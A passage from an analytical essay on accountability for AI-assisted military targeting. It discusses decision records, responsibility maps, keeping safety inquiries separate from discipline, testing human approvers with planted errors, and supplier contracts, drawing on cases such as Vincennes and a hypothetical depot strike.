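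The Vincennes case is the best evidence that detailed records help. The Aegis tapes supported Captain Rogers's claim that he had acted on false reports, but counted against the air-warfare officer who had passed them on. Even with those records, senior officers disagreed about whether the air-warfare officer deserved censure.

Keeping detailed records has drawbacks besides storage. Longo warns that data gathered to support operators can end up being used in decisions about promotion or fitness for duty. An officer who knows that investigators will check which tabs she opened may open each one for a second, which makes the record look better without making her review more careful. Kroll and colleagues cite a description of such paperwork as "expensive but meaningless rituals", and add that a large volume of irrelevant documents can be worse than none.

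Fuller records also increase the risk of hindsight bias, since someone who knows that children died will quickly find the one relevant report among two hundred. But a recording of the screen would make it easier to test how other officers would have decided.

### Maps of responsibility drawn up before use

An army can also decide who answers for what before it uses a decision aid. Porter and colleagues offer a notation for this, in which each line of a diagram connects an actor to an occurrence. The actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. The occurrence can be a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence, and an asterisk marks anything a machine decided, did or failed to do. A label on the line gives one of four senses of responsibility:

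- **Causal:** the actor was one of the causes.
- **Role:** the actor's post carried a relevant task or duty.
- **Legal:** the actor is liable to punishment or has to pay compensation.
- **Moral:** the actor meets the control and knowledge conditions, and may deserve blame.

An AI system can be a cause and can be given tasks, but it cannot have legal or moral responsibility. To count as a cause, something must be a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. In the depot case, the outdated register, the aid's reliance on old records and the officer's approval were each a necessary part of such a set.

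The table applies the notation to the depot strike, with the eleven deaths as the consequence.

| Party | Occurrence | Causal | Role | Legal | Moral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier | Omission: did not disclose the fault | Yes, if the army would have acted on it | Depends on the contract | To the army, if it broke the contract | Yes, if a cause |
| Data office | Omission: did not update the register | Yes | Yes | Discipline possible | Yes, for whoever could have updated it |
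| Decision aid | Decision*: nominated the depot | Yes | Task only | None | None |
| Commander | Decision: kept the two-minute limit and refused a second analyst | Yes, if more time or staff would have exposed the error | Yes | Possible breach of the duty of precaution | Yes, if a cause |
| Duty officer | Omission: did not ask about the missing vehicles | Yes, if the answer would have stopped the strike | Yes, if two minutes was enough | Discipline possible | Slight, if a cause |
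| Duty officer | Action: approved the strike | Yes | Yes | No war crime if her mistake was honest | Slight, because she had noticed something odd |

The duty officer needs two rows, one for her approval and one for not calling the intelligence desk. Her approval was certainly a cause, but her failure to call was a cause only if the desk would have told her about the families in time. If the desk knew nothing, she was still careless not to call, but calling would not have saved anyone. An inquiry that treats both as one failure to verify the target will miss this difference.

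Porter and colleagues draw a similar distinction using a hypothetical collision at sea. A remote operator is about to steer a crewless ship away from another vessel when the link fails. The ship's own collision-avoidance system takes over, but salt on the cameras prevents it from identifying the other vessel in time. The operator isn't morally responsible for failing to send the command, because sending it was impossible. But the operator might still have been able to warn the other crew, so Porter and colleagues add a separate line for the warning.

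Ryan and colleagues use such maps to look for problems in advance, with a method they adapted from safety studies of industrial processes. Reviewers check whether each task is missing, late, duplicated, insufficient, given to the wrong person or too much for the person who has it. In the depot case, the task of warning approvers about old records would count as missing, and an officer with two minutes for each target would count as overloaded.

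Ryan and colleagues tried the method on a program they are developing that predicts complications in people with diabetes. It revealed gaps, such as the need for somebody to assess the quality of the software tools used to build the program. But the review also relied on the clinician's judgment to catch several possible faults in the predictions, which the researchers recognised could lengthen consultations and increase the clinician's burden. If an army answered every question with "the approver will check", its map would make the approver responsible for almost everything, and a ministry could later use it against her.

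The maps take time from engineers, lawyers and users, and Ryan and colleagues concede that nobody can include every decision that affects safety. A simplified map may also omit people who are largely responsible for a failure. Longo's sample table of responsibilities covers interface engineers, operators, mission commanders and management, but has no separate row for the people who maintain the data, who were the most responsible in the depot case.

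### Keeping safety inquiries apart from discipline

Better records will still leave out what people were thinking, and people have reason to keep quiet if the investigator questioning them can also recommend punishment. Civil aviation addresses this by separating the investigation of causes from the assignment of blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, and proceedings to assign blame should be separate. The US Air Force has a similar system for serious crashes. Witnesses can speak to a safety board in confidence, and commanders may not use those statements for discipline. A second board gathers evidence for the public and the courts.

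American investigations of civilian deaths often combine these tasks. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* describes the usual procedure, an administrative investigation in which an officer takes statements, establishes what happened and makes recommendations. The article calls for those recommendations to include discipline where someone did wrong. That is reasonable if there is only one inquiry, but it gives the duty officer a reason not to mention that she noticed the missing vehicles.

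Separation does not mean that nobody is punished. Under a "just culture", people can report mistakes without fear of unfair blame, but some conduct still leads to discipline. A common version, which the American engineer and lawyer David Marx popularised in health care, distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

- **Error:** an officer means to reject a nomination but clicks on the wrong one. Her superiors should support her and fix the screen.
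- **Risk-taking:** she skips a phone call because everyone skips it and nothing has gone wrong so far. She needs coaching, and the army needs to find out why the shortcut became normal.
- **Recklessness:** she knows that families may be inside and approves without caring. Discipline is appropriate.

This classification has no category for an officer who disagrees with the rule itself. Longo adds one, reasonable disagreement, which would cover an officer who rejects many target nominations because she thinks the threshold is too low. Her superiors may overrule her, but they should not record her refusals as poor performance.

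Aviation's experience is encouraging but hard to apply to military command. Kroll and colleagues cite its protected reporting schemes as a way to let individuals report hazards safely while ensuring that organisations face consequences. But aircraft, training and regulation also improved over the decades, so it is unclear how much of aviation's good safety record comes from protecting individuals but not organisations. Airlines also learn about nearly every crash, whereas an army may never hear about a mistaken strike.

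Victims have a serious objection to letting witnesses speak in confidence, because the most damaging evidence may end up in a file that the families can't use in court. An army could even send embarrassing material to the safety board to hide it.

The usual reply is that confidentiality should cover witness statements but not physical facts. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the survivor of an American bomber crash sought the air force's report for a lawsuit against a propeller manufacturer. A federal appeals court protected the confidential statements but not the mechanics' factual findings about the wreckage. A safety inquiry also doesn't have to prevent a trial, as the convictions of Air France and Airbus show.

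This reply is weaker in war, because the families of people killed in a foreign strike usually have little chance of bringing a case. The army's report may be the only explanation they receive. If the army promises its witnesses confidentiality, it should also have to publish the facts. A compensation scheme such as Crootof's war torts would also help, because families could be paid without the witnesses' statements.

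### Making agencies and suppliers answer

These measures improve the response to mistakes or clarify who should prevent them, but an army can adopt them all and still rely on a human check that doesn't work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that people generally cannot perform the oversight that policies expect of them. The policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors "foist accountability" onto lower-level operators.

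Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing, provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on is effective, and publish the justification. This would shift the burden of proof from the operator, who now has to explain why she missed an error, to the agency that expected her to catch it.

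An army could test its approvers by planting known errors among sound nominations, with the usual screens and time limit. If they caught five out of 100, their true detection rate would probably be between about 2 and 11 per cent, far below the 70 per cent of the careful approver in the earlier example. The army could then no longer present approval as a serious safeguard. A high detection rate would be weaker evidence that approval works, because officers may concentrate harder during a test and the planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

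The same test could apply to other human safeguards, such as the challengers that Lieutenant General Said recommended after the Kabul strike. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent wasn't genuine. They also stress that an organisation should agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive. An army might commit to withdrawing an aid, or slowing the pace of strikes, if approvers catch fewer than half of the planted errors.

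Green wrote about government agencies in general, and armies will object that publishing test results would tell an enemy how to fool the system. Much of the justification could instead go to a parliamentary committee with security clearance, which would protect the details but lose the public scrutiny Green wants. Testing also takes time, which commanders lack once a war has begun, so the army should test the system before accepting it.

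Contracts can put similar pressure on suppliers. The army could require them to report known faults promptly, hand over trial results, give investigators access to logs at no extra charge and pay for harm caused by faults they concealed. In the depot case, the supplier would then have broken its contract by not reporting that the aid relied on old records.

A duty to disclose only known faults would reward suppliers for not looking, so the contract should also specify tests, including one of how the aid handles old data. The families would still gain little directly because contractual duties normally bind only the parties to the contract, as Porter and colleagues explain. Relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the American government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims because the deaths had resulted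 from combat. Where families can't sue, only the army can hold the supplier to its promises, and it may prefer not to if a dispute would expose its own mistakes.

### Secrecy, command and missing trials

A record of what the approver could see also reveals what the army can and cannot learn from its sources, so armies have good reasons to classify it, as well as bad ones. Tamper-evident logs, which Longo recommends for reconstructing incidents, would let an outsider with security clearance confirm that nobody had altered the record. They would not help anyone without access to the record, and the Pentagon's withheld report on Minab shows how long the public may have to wait for it.

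Commanders also shape the inquiries. A 2020 study by the Center for Civilians in Conflict and Columbia Law School's Human Rights Institute, cited by Just Security, reviewed more than 200 American military investigations into civilian harm. The commander who appoints the investigating officer also sets the questions, and the study found that signals about what the commander wanted could affect the scope and outcome. Investigating officers often lacked training in skills such as interviewing. They relied mainly on internal records, some flawed or outdated, and rarely spoke to survivors or visited the site. An inquiry into an outdated database entry could therefore rely on the same faulty records and repeat the error.

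Pentagon rules bar a directly involved unit from making the initial assessment of civilian harm, unless it is the command's own specialist cell. According to Just Security, no such rule applies to the fuller investigation. For Minab, the Pentagon said it would appoint a general from outside Central Command, which is better than letting the command investigate itself. But the general still belongs to the same military, and the Pentagon has cut many of the civilian-protection staff who could have advised him. Just Security's list of questions for the inquiry includes why any misidentification occurred, but not specifically what the approver could see or how long the approval took.

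Nobody appears to have published a military trial of any of these measures for AI-supported targeting. Longo calls his recommendations working hypotheses, and Ryan and colleagues have tested their maps mainly through expert and peer review. An army could run a trial without waiting for another strike by giving teams of investigators the same invented incident, some with a bare approval log and others with a full record. In half the cases the approver would be the captain, who could not reach the drone report, and in the other half the major, who left it unopened. If fuller records work, the teams that have them should blame the major more than the captain, while the others should blame both about equally.
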